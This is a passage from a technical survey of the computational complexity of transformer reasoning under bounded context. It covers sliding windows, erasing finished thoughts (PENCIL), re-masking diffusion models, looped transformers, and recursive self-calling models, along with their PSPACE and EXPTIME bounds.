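A polynomial window is thus enough for QBF. It is also enough for Go under the basic ko rule if EXPTIME equals PSPACE, which few people expect. An exponential window is enough to decide whether two regular expressions with squaring are equivalent.

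Nobody has proved that the classes in the right-hand column are larger than those in the left-hand one, since P versus PSPACE and EXPTIME versus EXPSPACE are both open. But longer windows do add power. A transformer with a quadratic window can solve some problems that need more than linear space, which no transformer with a linear window can solve, however many tokens it writes.

### Fewer tokens per machine step

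In the queue simulation, each step of the Turing machine requires about one pass through the queue, so t steps with s cells take O(t·s) tokens. With a million cells, changing one symbol takes about a million tokens. Zhou and Lu credit Dale Schuurmans and colleagues with the first universal model with a bounded window, in 2024. That model also treated the context as a circular queue.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, December 2025) reduces the number of tokens to O(t·sᶜ), where c can be any positive number, while keeping the window at O(s). Li and Wang split the tape at the head into two stacks. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other, so the machine only accesses the tops of the stacks.

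Each stack is spread over k levels of queues. Let B be about s^(1/k). Level i has room for 2Bⁱ symbols, and the top of the stack is in level 1, where one pass through the queue takes only O(B) tokens. When level 1 fills up, half of its contents move to level 2, and when it runs empty, it refills from level 2. Deeper levels work the same way. A transfer to or from level i takes about Bⁱ tokens, but such transfers are at least about Bⁱ⁻¹ machine steps apart, so each level adds O(B) tokens per step on average. Because k is fixed, the total over all levels is O(s^(1/k)) tokens per step.

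For a million cells, ignoring constant factors, two levels reduce the number of tokens per step to about 1,000, and three levels reduce it to about 100. This requires a larger model, with 6k attention heads for each tape of the machine, because every queue needs a head that looks back by its own fixed distance. The heads can also be spread over several layers. Li and Wang leave open whether a model of constant size could work with only a constant number of tokens per step.

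### How short can the window be?

A run of t steps uses O(t) cells, so a window of O(t) tokens is always long enough. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) lowers this bound to O(√(t log t)).

Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. During one block the heads stay close to where they started, so the outcome depends on a few stretches of tape of about b cells each. Earlier blocks left those stretches as they are, and their outcomes depend on still earlier blocks. Tracing this back gives a tree with at most t/b levels, in which each node has a value about b bits long. An ordinary recursive evaluation would keep one value for every level, which takes b · t/b = t bits and saves nothing. But James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm in 2024 that evaluates such a tree in only

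O(b + (t/b) · log b)

cells. It does calculations in cells that already hold other values, by adding to them and later subtracting again. The two terms are about equal when b is √(t log t), and this gives the bound.

Together with WINDOW = SPACE, this implies that a window of O(√(t log t)) tokens is enough for any computation of t steps, if the input fits. For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million tokens, ignoring the constant factor. Using the smaller window takes more time, because the algorithm recomputes values instead of storing them. The counting bound allows a machine with so few cells to run for up to 2^(O(√(t log t))) steps, and the transformer has to write tokens for each one. The result is therefore not a practical way to shorten the context.

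The theorem also implies that some problems need only O(s) cells but nearly s² steps. It doesn't prove that a model which keeps every token needs far more context for these problems than a model with a sliding window, because the known upper bound doesn't rule out a chain of only about s tokens doing the work of s² machine steps.

### Erasing finished thoughts

A sliding window drops the oldest token whatever it contains, so the model has to keep copying the parts of the tape that have not changed. In *PENCIL* (2025), Yang, Srebro and colleagues let the model mark what can go. To start a piece of work, the model writes a call marker after the existing context C. It then writes its thoughts T, a separator, the answer A and a return marker. As soon as the return marker appears, a simple program outside the model replaces

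C, call marker, T, separator, A, return marker

with C followed by A. The thoughts and all three markers are gone, and the model continues from the shorter text.

The program always matches the return marker with the last separator before it, and that separator with the last call marker before it, so calls can be nested like brackets. To evaluate a quantified formula, the model opens a call for each value of the first variable, and inside it a call for each value of the next one. When a branch is finished, the program discards everything in it except the result, "true" or "false". On formulas with 10 variables, discarding these tokens reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649, although the total number of tokens stayed the same. It also made small trained models much more accurate. While the model works on T, it can still read C, unlike a model that opens a separate context for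 each subproblem.

The answer can itself begin with a call marker. The model then replaces one question with another, usually simpler one, and continues from there. If there is no earlier context C, this amounts to summarizing the text. This form of the rule is enough to prove the general theorem, which states that for every Turing machine there is a fixed-size transformer that uses the rule to simulate T steps on S cells with O(T) tokens in total and a context of O(S).

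### What the summary has to contain

Yang and colleagues define precisely what a summary must preserve. Write state(x) for the summary of a text x. It is a state function if three conditions hold:

- the model's next token is the same after state(x) as after x;
- if state(x) = state(x′), then the two texts still have the same state after we append the same tokens to both;
- summarizing a summary changes nothing, so state(state(x)) = state(x).

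Preserving the next token is not enough, because a summary that left out a distant tape cell would still give the correct next token until the head reached that cell. The condition on appended tokens rules out such summaries. Together, the conditions guarantee that the run continues from the summary exactly as the original run would have.

For a Turing machine, the state is its configuration. Each token in the chain records one step, as usual, and the summary uses the same kind of token to describe a made-up run that writes out the tape from left to right and then brings the head back to its place. If the tape contains a b a with the head on the first cell, the summary has four tokens: write a and move right, write b and move right, write a and move left, write b and move left. The model can continue from the summary as it would from a real run, since it finds the symbol under the head in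 the same way. The summary is at most about twice as long as the part of the tape in use.

### When to summarize

In PENCIL, the model summarizes its text as soon as the text is at least twice as long as its summary would be. Summarizing after every machine step would keep the context short, but the model would have to write a full summary each time. If it never summarized, the context would grow with the running time.

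Suppose the summary always has 100 tokens and the machine runs for 10,000 steps:

| When the model summarizes | Total tokens | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| never | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| after every step | 1,030,000 | 203 |
| when the text has doubled | 20,200 | 302 |

(The totals include two markers for each summary.)

The general proof is a short sum. Let m₀ be the length of the starting text, mᵢ the length of the i-th summary, and dᵢ the number of machine steps between summary i − 1 and summary i. When the model begins summary i, the text has mᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ tokens, so the doubling rule gives

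mᵢ ≤ ½ (mᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ).

Now add up these inequalities. If M is the total length of all the summaries, then

M ≤ ½ (m₀ + M + T), and therefore M ≤ m₀ + T.

The summaries together are therefore at most as long as the starting text plus the run itself. There are at most T summaries, each with two markers, so the total is at most 4T + m₀ tokens.

To bound the context length, let S now be the length of the longest state in the run. One step before the model summarizes, the text is shorter than 2S, so it has at most 2S tokens when the summary begins. With the summary and the markers, the context never exceeds 3S + 2 tokens.

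The transformer has to simulate the machine, detect when the text has doubled, and write the summary. It can calculate the summary's length in advance from the leftmost and rightmost cells the head has visited and the head's current position. The construction uses averaging hard attention, and its position encoding is the token's index, so the precision has to grow with log S. Li and Wang's models have the opposite trade-off, with constant precision but more than a constant number of tokens per step.

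With a polynomial context, PENCIL therefore solves every problem in PSPACE. It cannot solve any others, since a Turing machine can store the context and recompute each token in polynomial space.

Brösamle and Eckstein also studied a model that writes summaries, and proved the same bounds of O(t) tokens and O(s) context for softmax attention with low precision. Their transformer needs depth and width that grow with log s. It periodically writes the head positions in binary and finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which takes about one layer per bit. If the same kind of model keeps every token, the depth and width grow with log t, which can be much larger than log s in a long search. An exhaustive search over 1,000 variables can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so log t is about 1,000, while log s is only a small multiple of 10.

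### Diffusion models that can re-mask tokens

These results hold regardless of the order in which the model writes. If a process repeatedly overwrites a state of S symbols and each update is easy to compute, a Turing machine can simulate it in little more than S cells by storing the state and computing each update. If the process can also simulate a Turing machine's steps within the state, then with a state of polynomial size it can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

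A masked diffusion model starts with the input followed by a row of mask symbols. In each round it predicts a token for every masked position and keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, often several at once. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) showed that keeping several tokens per round makes some computations much faster. For example, deciding whether a graph is connected takes only O(log n) rounds.

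But an ordinary masked diffusion model never changes a token once it has filled it in. With S positions it is finished after at most S rounds, and each round takes about S² operations, so a Turing-style computer with random access can do the whole calculation in about S³ steps, up to logarithmic factors. A polynomial context therefore gives only problems in P, the same limit as for a chain of thought that keeps everything. Filling in positions in any order doesn't help much either. If both models produce one token at a time, a left-to-right model can imitate the other one by writing down each position along with its token. (For this comparison, Yang and colleagues give the left-to-right model the same kind of network, and let it read the remaining mask symbols.)

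A diffusion model can erase a position and use it again if it has an added output at each position that can turn a token back into a mask. Its context then works like a computer's memory. This re-masking model can simulate a parallel machine, in which many processors share one memory. If the machine runs for T rounds and uses S memory cells, the model can simulate it in O(T) rounds with a context of O(S). The ordinary diffusion model's construction needs a context proportional to the total work of all the processors, because every write to memory uses up a new position.

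A parallel machine with a single processor is an ordinary computer, so re-masking models with a polynomial context can solve every problem in PSPACE. The model can also insert and delete mask symbols, so the polynomial limit has to apply to the longest text during the run, not only to the text at the start. In experiments with Sudoku, a small re-masking model was more accurate than larger models that could not erase.

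### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. It keeps its intermediate results in its internal vectors between passes, so it doesn't have to write them as tokens.

In the simplest version, the model overwrites the same S vectors in every pass and writes no tokens until it answers. Each vector can hold one cell of a Turing machine's tape and, if the head is there, the machine's state. If attention can look in both directions, every position can read its two neighbors, so one pass can carry out one step of the machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can store all the vectors and recompute them pass by pass. A model with polynomially many positions, logarithmic precision and exponentially many passes therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. With only polynomially many passes, it solves only problems in P, so the gain from looping, like the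 gain from discarding tokens, depends on a very long run.

A model can also combine looping with writing. Zhou and Lu start from the faster queue simulation and let the model make L passes per token, simulating one step of the queue machine in each pass. This divides both the window length and the total number of tokens by L, giving O(s/L) and O(t·s^(1/k)/L) respectively, for any L up to about s^(1/k).

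The difficulty is that each pass can read only what the same pass produced at earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu solve this by choosing the length of the queue carefully. Take a queue of seven symbols and three passes per token, and number the symbols in the order in which the machine appends them:

| Token | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
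| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

When symbol 11 is at the back of the queue, symbol 5 is at the front, which is in the same column of the table and two rows up. The same is true throughout the table because the back and front of the queue are six symbols apart and each row holds three. Each pass therefore needs to look back only two tokens, so a window of three tokens is enough instead of seven. Only the symbols in the first column appear in the text.

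This is consistent with WINDOW = SPACE, because that theorem covers only models whose next token depends on nothing except the text in the window. For those models, a window of s/L tokens gives only s/L cells. A looped model also stores the result of every pass in a cache, and these stored vectors carry information from tokens that have already left the window. The cache has L entries for each of about s/L positions, so its total size is still proportional to s. The number of passes doesn't fall either. With a million tape cells and 1,000 passes per token, the model could use a window of about 1,000 positions and about one token per machine step, up to constant factors, but its cache would still have about a million entries.

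Zhou and Lu also assume that the cache already has the input in the right columns when the run begins. They don't count the computation needed to put it there, and they don't show that a transformer reading a prompt in the ordinary way would arrange it this way.

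## Proofs for a model that can call itself

A model that discards old tokens still does all its work in one context. AI agents often instead hand part of a task to a fresh copy of the model, which works in its own context and reports only the result. If copies can start further copies without limit, a context of polynomial length is enough for every problem in EXPTIME. That includes Go under the basic ko rule, which a model with a single polynomial context can solve only if PSPACE = EXPTIME. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of suspended contexts or the total number of tokens, and its proofs use enormous numbers of both.

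### Calls, returns and the stack

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues, who had developed PENCIL, defined a minimal system of this kind, called the recursive model. It consists of one transformer and a simple program that manages a stack of contexts, or frames. The transformer reads only the top frame and writes there until the text ends with a call or a return.

- To call itself, the model writes a call marker, a question q and a closing marker. The program deletes all of this from the frame, suspends the frame, and puts a new one on top that contains only q.
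- To return, the model writes a return marker, an answer a and a closing marker. The program deletes the whole top frame and appends a to the frame below, which becomes active again.

When the bottom frame returns, the run is over and a is the output. If the calls go on forever, there is no output.

PENCIL also has nested calls, but every unfinished call takes up room in its context. The recursive model keeps unfinished calls on the stack, where the new frame cannot read them.

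Yang and colleagues therefore measure the active context separately from the total stack size, which is the sum of the lengths of all open frames. Only the active context has to fit in the transformer's attention window, and only its length affects the computation per token. The suspended frames can be stored on disk, though the theory ignores the time it takes to move them back and forth.

RM(S, D, T) is the class of problems that some recursive model can decide with at most S tokens in any frame, at most D frames open at once, and at most T tokens in total. With D = 1 the model cannot make calls, so it produces an ordinary chain of thought and keeps every token. The transformer is idealized in the same way as in PENCIL.

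The program deletes the question, so the calling frame later contains an answer but no record of the question. In one variant the calling frame keeps the question, and in another every frame begins with the original input. The exponential-time theorem holds for both variants.

### A quantified formula, call by call

Take the formula

there exists x such that for all y there exists z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or y or not z).

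The model can evaluate the formula by setting one variable per call. Each frame contains the formula and the values chosen so far. The model first calls itself with the next variable set to 0 (false) and then, if necessary, with it set to 1 (true). For a "there exists" variable, it returns "true" as soon as one answer is "true", and for a "for all" variable, it returns "false" as soon as one answer is "false". Once all three variables have values, it checks the clauses directly.

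| Frame | Values in it | Answers it receives | Answer it returns | Frames open when it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | false, true | true | 1 |
| 2 | x=0 | false | false | 2 |
| 3 | x=0, y=0 | false, false | false | 3 |
| 4 | x=0, y=0, z=0 | | false | 4 |
| 5 | x=0, y=0, z=1 | | false | 4 |
| 6 | x=1 | true, true | true | 2 |
| 7 | x=1, y=0 | true | true | 3 |
| 8 | x=1, y=0, z=0 | | true | 4 |
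| 9 | x=1, y=1 | false, true | true | 3 |
| 10 | x=1, y=1, z=0 | | false | 4 |
| 11 | x=1, y=1, z=1 | | true | 4 |

In frames 4 and 5, x and y are both 0, so the clause (x or y) is false whatever z is. Frame 3 therefore receives "false" for both values of z and returns "false". Frame 2 needs "true" for both values of y, so it returns "false" without trying y = 1, which rules out x = 0.

With x = 1, the first clause always holds. If y = 0, the third clause requires z = 0, which the model tries first. If y = 1, the second clause requires z = 1, so z = 0 fails and z = 1 succeeds. The right z depends on y, which the formula allows because "there exists z" comes after "for all y". Frame 6 now has two "true" answers, and frame 1 returns "true".

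When frame 11 is active, the stack contains:

- frame 1: the formula, and the answer "false" for x = 0;
- frame 6: the formula, x = 1, and the answer "true" for y = 0;
- frame 9: the formula, x = 1, y = 1, and the answer "false" for z = 0;
- frame 11: the formula and all three values.

The other seven frames are gone. A frame doesn't need to keep its old questions here, because the model can tell from the number of answers which value to try next. The model opened 11 of the 15 possible frames and checked five of the eight complete assignments.

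With n variables, the full tree has 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 frames, but at most n + 1 frames are open at once. For 50 variables and a formula of 1,000 symbols, a frame has about 1,050 tokens and the stack has about 54,000, while the tree has more than a quadrillion leaves.

For QBF, even the whole stack has polynomial size. A model that discards tokens could keep all of it in one context, so the calls make the active context about 50 times shorter in this example but don't let the model solve any new problems. This holds whenever the number of open frames is polynomial, since D frames of at most S tokens fit in about D·S cells of a Turing machine. To get beyond PSPACE with a polynomial context, the stack has to be more than polynomially deep.

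### Exponential time in a small context

The main theorem has no limit on depth or on total tokens. For every S(n) ≥ n,

TIME(2^(O(S))) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞).

There is a matching upper bound, so recursive models with polynomial contexts decide exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

A frame needs the n input tokens plus O(log T) more to simulate a run of T steps. Ignoring constant factors, a run of a trillion steps needs about 40 tokens beyond the input in a frame and, by Williams's theorem, about 6 million tokens in a sliding window. A model that keeps everything and writes one token per machine step needs a trillion tokens.

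Recursion doesn't shorten the input. If the task is to find one sentence in a long document, the difficulty is reading the document, and recursion doesn't help with that unless the model has another way to fetch the right part.

### A proof by alternation

One proof goes through the theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, by which alternating machines with O(S) cells decide exactly the problems in TIME(2^(O(S))). It may seem odd that so few cells are enough to check an exponentially long run. Suppose a deterministic machine M runs for T steps. A complete record would be a huge grid, with a row for each time and a column for each cell. But each entry depends on only three entries in the row before, those for the same cell and its two neighbors. (An entry also records the state of M if the head is on that cell.)

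So the alternating machine never stores a row. It checks claims of the form "at time t, cell i contains a":

1. In existential states, it guesses three entries for time t − 1 that together would produce a.
2. In a universal state, it branches, and each branch checks one of the three guesses as a new claim.
3. At time 0, it compares the claim with the input.

If a claim is true, the machine can guess the true entries, and all the branches accept. If the claim is false, any three entries that would produce it include a false one, and the branch that checks this entry fails. By induction on t, the machine accepts exactly the true claims. To decide whether M accepts, the machine guesses the position of M's head at time T and checks the claim that M is in an accepting state there. A claim consists of a symbol and two numbers of O(log T) bits each, so it fits in O(S) cells when T is 2^(O(S)).

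The recursive model then evaluates this alternating machine much as it evaluated the formula. Yang and colleagues assume that each configuration c has exactly two successors, c₀ and c₁. This loses nothing, because a choice among several moves can become a series of two-way choices, and a dummy successor can fill any gap. (The dummy rejects after an existential state and accepts after a universal one, so it never changes the result.) A frame for c goes through three stages:

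| The frame contains | The model writes |
|---|---|
| c | a call with the question c₀ |
| c, b₀ | a call with the question c₁ |
| c, b₀, b₁ | a return with the combined answer |

b₀ and b₁ are the two one-bit answers. The model combines them with OR if c is existential and with AND if c is universal. If c has halted, the model returns the result immediately.

The transformer's hardest task is to write c₀ or c₁, which is a copy of c with one step carried out. The construction encodes configurations as PENCIL summaries are encoded, so the transformer can find the symbol under the head by the same method. It then looks up the rule and writes out the tape again with the change. A transformer of fixed size can do all of this. The frame contains at most two configurations and a few extra tokens, so its length is O(S).

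Every branch of the alternating machine halts, so no configuration can occur twice on the same branch. The machine has at most 2^(O(S)) configurations, so at most that many frames can be open at once. The proof needs a stack roughly this deep because every claim leads back to time 0. For a run of a billion steps, each number in a claim has only about 30 bits, but more than a billion frames are open at once.

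### A proof by recomputing the past

The other proof doesn't use alternation. The model works out what a machine is doing at time t by calling itself about time t − 1. Let "the rule at time t − 1" be the entry in the machine's table for state(t − 1) and symbol(t − 1). Then:

- state(t) is the new state given by the rule at time t − 1.
- position(t) is position(t − 1) plus the move given by that rule.
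- cell(t, p) is the symbol written by that rule if p = position(t − 1), and otherwise cell(t − 1, p).
- symbol(t), the symbol under the head, is cell(t, position(t)).

The answers at time 0 follow from the input and the starting state. A fifth function calls state(0), state(1), state(2) and so on until the machine accepts or rejects.

The machine in the earlier example starts on cell 0 and writes a, b, c, d, e while moving right, right, left, left, right. To find the symbol under its head at time 5, the model calls position(5), which returns 1, and then cell(5, 1). The head was on cell 0 at time 4, so cell 1 did not change in that step, and the model calls cell(4, 1). The head was on cell 1 at time 3, so the model looks up the rule for that step and finds that the machine wrote d.

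When the chain of thought keeps everything, attention finds the same d among the earlier steps. The recursive model has no such list of steps, so it recomputes a position or state from the start of the run each time it needs one.

A frame contains the function's name, the input, the numbers t and p in binary, and a few answers. It makes a constant number of calls before it returns, and each returned answer begins with a separator, so the transformer can determine its next step by counting separators. The transformer also has to subtract 1 from a binary number, compare two positions and look up a rule. Yang and colleagues only outline this transformer, and refer to PENCIL for the components.

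This proof divides any computation into subproblems, even when each step depends on the one before. Recursion therefore helps with more than problems that divide neatly, such as formulas and games. The subproblems are short to state, but many are hardly easier than the original problem.

### The cost in tokens

position(t) calls position(t − 1) twice, once directly and once through symbol(t − 1), so the number of calls at least doubles with every time step.

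For an upper bound, let M(t) be the largest number of calls that state(t), position(t) or cell(t, p) can set off. If we replace each call to symbol by its two parts, position and cell, then each of these functions makes at most four calls about time t − 1. Hence

M(t) ≤ 4·M(t − 1) + O(1),

which gives O(4ᵗ). For position(20) the number of calls is somewhere between about a million and about a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

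The theorem needs T = 2^(O(S)) steps, so the total number of tokens can reach 2^(2^(O(S))), which is doubly exponential. For a run of a billion steps, even the lower bound has about 300 million digits. The proof by alternation has the same problem, because every frame makes two calls, so the tree of calls doubles in size with each level, and it has exponentially many levels.

An older result about stacks partly answers whether recursion always needs this many resources or only these two proofs do. *A Simulation Result for Simultaneously Bounded AuxPDAs* (Nishino, 1994) considers nondeterministic machines with S cells of ordinary memory and an unlimited stack. It shows that if such a machine switches between adding and removing stack symbols O(T) times, a nondeterministic machine without a stack can solve the same problem in space O(S·log T).

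A recursive model is a machine of this kind, with the active context in ordinary memory and the suspended frames on the stack. If S is polynomial and the total number of tokens is exponential, log T is polynomial, and so is S·log T. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that nondeterministic polynomial space equals PSPACE. So with a polynomial context and exponentially many tokens, the basic recursive model solves only problems in PSPACE, no more than a sliding window does. If EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, as most theorists expect, solving Go this way takes more than 2^(nᵏ) tokens for every k.

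### Caching answers

Almost all of these calls are repeats. A run of 20 steps has 21 possible times and 41 cells within reach of the head, so there are fewer than 1,000 different calls across all the functions. If the program outside the model saves every answer in a table and looks it up when a call repeats, the model works out each answer only once. A run of T steps has on the order of T² different calls. If T is 2^(O(S)), then T² is also 2^(O(S)), so caching reduces the amount of computation from doubly exponential to exponential.

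The saved answers remain valid because the model is deterministic and a new frame contains only its question, so the same question always gets the same answer. PENCIL does not guarantee this, because the model can still read the text before the call and may use it.

For the same reason, a question must never come up again while an earlier call with that question is still open. The new frame would repeat the old one's work, reach the same question again, and so on forever. A run that ends therefore never has more open frames than there are different questions of at most S tokens, which is 2^(O(S)).

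Both arguments go back to a theorem about pushdown automata that Stephen Cook published in 1971. A pushdown automaton has a finite set of states, a stack, and a head that reads the input. In Cook's version, the head can move in both directions. *Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (Glück, 2013) turns the proof into a recursive program of a few lines. Until the automaton removes the symbol now on top of its stack, its actions depend only on its current state, the position of its head, and that symbol. The program's one function takes these three things and returns the situation in which the automaton removes the symbol.

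The program can take time exponential in the number of possible situations if it has no table. A table limits it to at most two calls per situation, and the number of situations is proportional to the length of the input, so the program runs in linear time. It can therefore be much faster than the automaton it simulates, which takes about 2ⁿ steps if it forms every possible stack of n zeros and ones.

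For the recursive model, such a table would have exponentially many entries, in addition to the exponentially deep stack. Yang and colleagues mention caching as an option but leave it out of the basic model. Caching doesn't change which problems the model can solve when tokens are unlimited.

### What recursion saves

Recursion saves only context. This follows from a result by Yang, Li and colleagues. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) shows that an ordinary chain-of-thought transformer, given the complete trace of a recursive run, can continue it exactly as the recursive model would. The trace includes the text of all suspended and finished frames. The transformer needs only a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. It uses the call and return markers to work out which calls are still open, and hence which tokens belong to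 the active frame, then applies the recursive model's rule to those tokens.

In the formula example, the ordinary model would have all 11 frames in its context, while the recursive model has only one at a time. Recursion therefore adds no computing power if the context is long enough to hold the complete trace.

### Only two open frames

A recursive model with at most two frames open at once can solve every problem in SPACE(S) with a context of O(S), and no larger constant depth lets it solve more. Models that use a sliding window or write summaries have the same power. Yang and colleagues point out that several published systems allow only one level of calls, so the theorem applies to these systems.

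The construction is summarization in a different form. Let N be the maximum length of a summary of the machine's configuration. The upper frame starts with a summary, simulates 2N machine steps at one token each, and returns a new summary to the lower frame, preceded by an opening call marker. The lower frame then ends with an unfinished call. The model writes the closing marker, which starts a new upper frame with the summary as its question. At the same time, the program deletes the call from the lower frame, returning it to its previous length.

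The model writes a summary of at most N tokens after every 2N machine steps, so it writes about 1.5 tokens per step. With N = 100, a run of 10,000 steps takes 50 upper frames and about 15,000 tokens, and no frame is much longer than 400 tokens.

The opening marker inside the answer is essential. Normally an answer stays in the calling frame permanently, so a frame of at most S tokens has room for at most S answers. (An empty answer takes up no room, but it leaves the calling frame unchanged, so the model repeats the same call forever.) The definition in the September paper allows only ordinary tokens in an answer, which rules out such a marker. With at most two frames open at once, the whole run then has at most S + 1 frames and on the order of S² tokens, so a model with polynomial context can solve only problems in P. The limit to P holds for every constant depth, with a larger exponent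 in the token bound.

The variant in which the calling frame keeps its questions has a similar problem, because the lower frame would collect every summary. The two proofs for exponential time don't have this problem, because each of their frames makes only a constant number of calls and the answers are short.

### Earlier recursive machines

Savitch's *Recursive Turing Machines* (1977) added recursive calls to the Turing machine. Each call gets its own workspace and returns a result to its caller. Savitch studied how much time and storage a machine without recursion needs to do the same work, and found that an ordinary multitape machine can simulate t steps of a recursive one in O(t) steps.

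The model also yields a new derivation of Savitch's theorem of 1970, which states that a deterministic machine needs at most about S² cells to do what a nondeterministic machine does with S. As in the completeness proof for QBF, a recursive procedure splits the run at its midpoint. It tries every configuration there and calls itself on both halves. The calls nest O(S) levels deep, and each level stores a few configurations of length O(S), so the stack stays small although the search is very long, as in the formula example.

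A Turing machine can overwrite its own cells, so it can solve everything in SPACE(S) without calls. In a recursive model, the text of a frame gets shorter only when the program deletes a call. The model can therefore reuse its memory only through calls, which is why even one level of them makes a difference.

The gap between shallow and deep recursion also appears with much less memory. *Subclasses of Ptime interpreted by programming languages* (Bhaskar, Kop and Simonsen) studies a small language, designed by Neil Jones, whose programs can take strings apart but cannot build new ones. Each call can therefore store only a few positions in the input, which takes O(log n) bits. With unrestricted recursion, these programs decide exactly the problems in P. If every call must be a tail call, meaning that the caller returns the call's answer unchanged, they decide exactly the problems in logarithmic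 space. P and logarithmic space are TIME(2^(O(S))) and SPACE(S) for S = log n.

The slowdown is similar too. A program in this language may need exponential time to simulate a machine that runs in polynomial time. Bhaskar and colleagues show that programs limited to 2^((log n)ᵏ) steps, for some fixed k, decide exactly the class NC, which contains the problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Most theorists expect NC to be smaller than P.

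## Proofs of what recursion cannot reach, and what exponential space needs

With recursion, a model with a polynomial context can solve the problems in EXPTIME but no others, however deep the calls go. To solve every problem in EXPSPACE, the model needs a different kind of memory, such as an external store.

### Filling in a table of answers

Like caching, the upper bound relies on the fact that a repeated question always gets the same answer. If no frame holds more than L symbols, there are only 2^(O(L)) possible questions. For example, with 10 different symbols and L = 10, there are about 11 billion. A computer can list them all and work out the answers without following the recursion.

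Yang and colleagues use such a table to prove their upper bound. Every answer starts blank. In each round, the computer runs each question's frame in turn, from the beginning. When the frame makes a call, the computer looks up the answer in the table from the previous round. If that entry is still blank, it abandons the frame until the next round. If the frame returns, the computer writes its answer in the table.

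Suppose there are only four questions:

| Question | What its frame does | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A | calls B and C, returns "yes" if both answers are "yes" | "no", from round 3 |
| B | returns "yes" | "yes", from round 1 |
| C | calls B, returns the opposite | "no", from round 2 |
| D | calls D | always blank |

Nothing changes in round 4, so the computer stops. Any question still blank, like D, would never get an answer from the recursive model either.

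An entry can change only once, from blank to an answer, so there are at most about as many rounds as questions. Each frame also has only 2^(O(L)) possible contents. Within that many steps it returns, reaches a blank entry, outgrows its L symbols or starts repeating itself, and the computer can detect all four. Multiplying the number of rounds, the number of questions and the time per frame gives

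2^(O(L)) · 2^(O(L)) · 2^(O(L)) = 2^(O(L)).

If L is polynomial, this is exponential time.

If a recursive model with a polynomial context could decide whether two regular expressions with squaring are equivalent, the table would decide it in exponential time, and EXPTIME would equal EXPSPACE. Few theorists expect the two classes to be equal, but proving them different would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a new result from October that simulates t steps of a one-tape machine using about t^(2/5) cells. This is still far from the arbitrarily small exponents that would separate P from PSPACE.

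The limit is unconditional for any fixed context length. For example, a model with a context of O(n²) tokens cannot solve every problem in EXPTIME, because some of them need about 2^(n³) steps.

### Depth times context

When the calls are not very deep, a Turing machine can store the whole stack in O(D·L) cells, where D is the maximum number of frames and L is the maximum number of tokens in each frame.

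Yang and colleagues prove this for constant D, where the bound is O(L). Their simulation also works when D grows with the input, so we can infer that a model with polynomial depth and polynomial context stays within PSPACE. With exponential depth, D·L is exponential, so the bound only limits the model to EXPSPACE, and the table gives a tighter limit.

A third bound depends on the total number of tokens T. Nishino's result on machines with a stack implies that a model with exponentially many tokens stays within PSPACE, even if its stack is exponentially deep. Cutting the run into pieces shows this for the recursive model.

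The steps of the run form a tree. If a frame makes many calls, each step has two branches, one for the next call and one for the rest of the frame. In a large tree like this, some subtree contains between roughly one third and two thirds of the steps. To check that a question has a certain answer, a machine guesses the question and answer at the root of that subtree. It checks the subtree separately, then checks the rest of the tree with the guessed answer filled in. Both pieces are smaller by a constant factor, so O(log T) levels of cuts reach single steps. The machine tries all guesses one after another and stores only the current ones, which takes O(L·log T) cells, as in Nishino's bound.

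*The Recognition of Deterministic CFLs in Small Time and Space* describes a small-scale version from 1979. Stephen Cook showed that a Turing machine with log² n cells can recognize any deterministic context-free language, the kind that a deterministic pushdown automaton accepts in one pass. Here L and log T are both about log n, so the cutting argument uses the same space. But Cook's algorithm runs in polynomial time, about n⁵ steps, while trying all the guesses takes much longer.

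A recursive run can be longer than exponential and still halt. Its stack can be 2^(O(L)) frames deep, and each frame can make up to 2^(O(L)) calls, so the call tree can have as many as 2^(2^(O(L))) frames, but no more. The doubly exponential length of runs in the two constructions for EXPTIME is therefore the worst possible.

### One stack is not a tape

An exponentially deep stack doesn't give exponential space, even though it stores exponentially many symbols, because the model can read only the top frame. The result of a call therefore depends only on its question, which has at most L symbols. If a call could also read a memory of M cells, its result might depend on all of them. A table of call results would then need an entry for each of the 2^(O(M)) possible contents of the memory, so its size would be doubly exponential when M is exponential.

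To get back to a suspended frame, the model has to return from every frame above it. Each return erases a frame and passes on at most L symbols. But a Turing machine can move back and forth over its tape without losing anything. Li and Wang's faster simulation needed two stacks to reproduce this movement. With a single stack, the model can keep what it removes from the stack only in the active context.

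Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, measured how much context this takes in a simple task. An agent receives n blocks of text one at a time and has to output them in the same order after the last one arrives. It may move and copy blocks but not compress them. A context of constant size is enough if the agent's memory has addresses, but if the memory is a single stack, the context must have room for at least half of the blocks, and for 1,000 blocks it must have room for 501.

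Letting the model read the suspended frames, even without changing them, would let it solve every problem in EXPSPACE, because alternating exponential time equals EXPSPACE. The model could simulate an alternating machine that runs for exponentially many steps by storing one of the machine's choices in each frame. As in the evaluation of QBF, each frame would try both options and combine the answers with OR or AND. Once the choices are fixed, the rest is an ordinary exponential-time computation, which a recursive model can do if it can look up the choices in the frames below. The basic model can't look them up, and copying them all into each new frame would make the frames exponentially long.

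### Cook's theorem

Cook (1971) proved the limit on recursion in *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers*. For every S(n) of at least log n, machines with S(n) cells of ordinary workspace and a stack of unlimited height decide exactly the problems in TIME(2^(O(S))).

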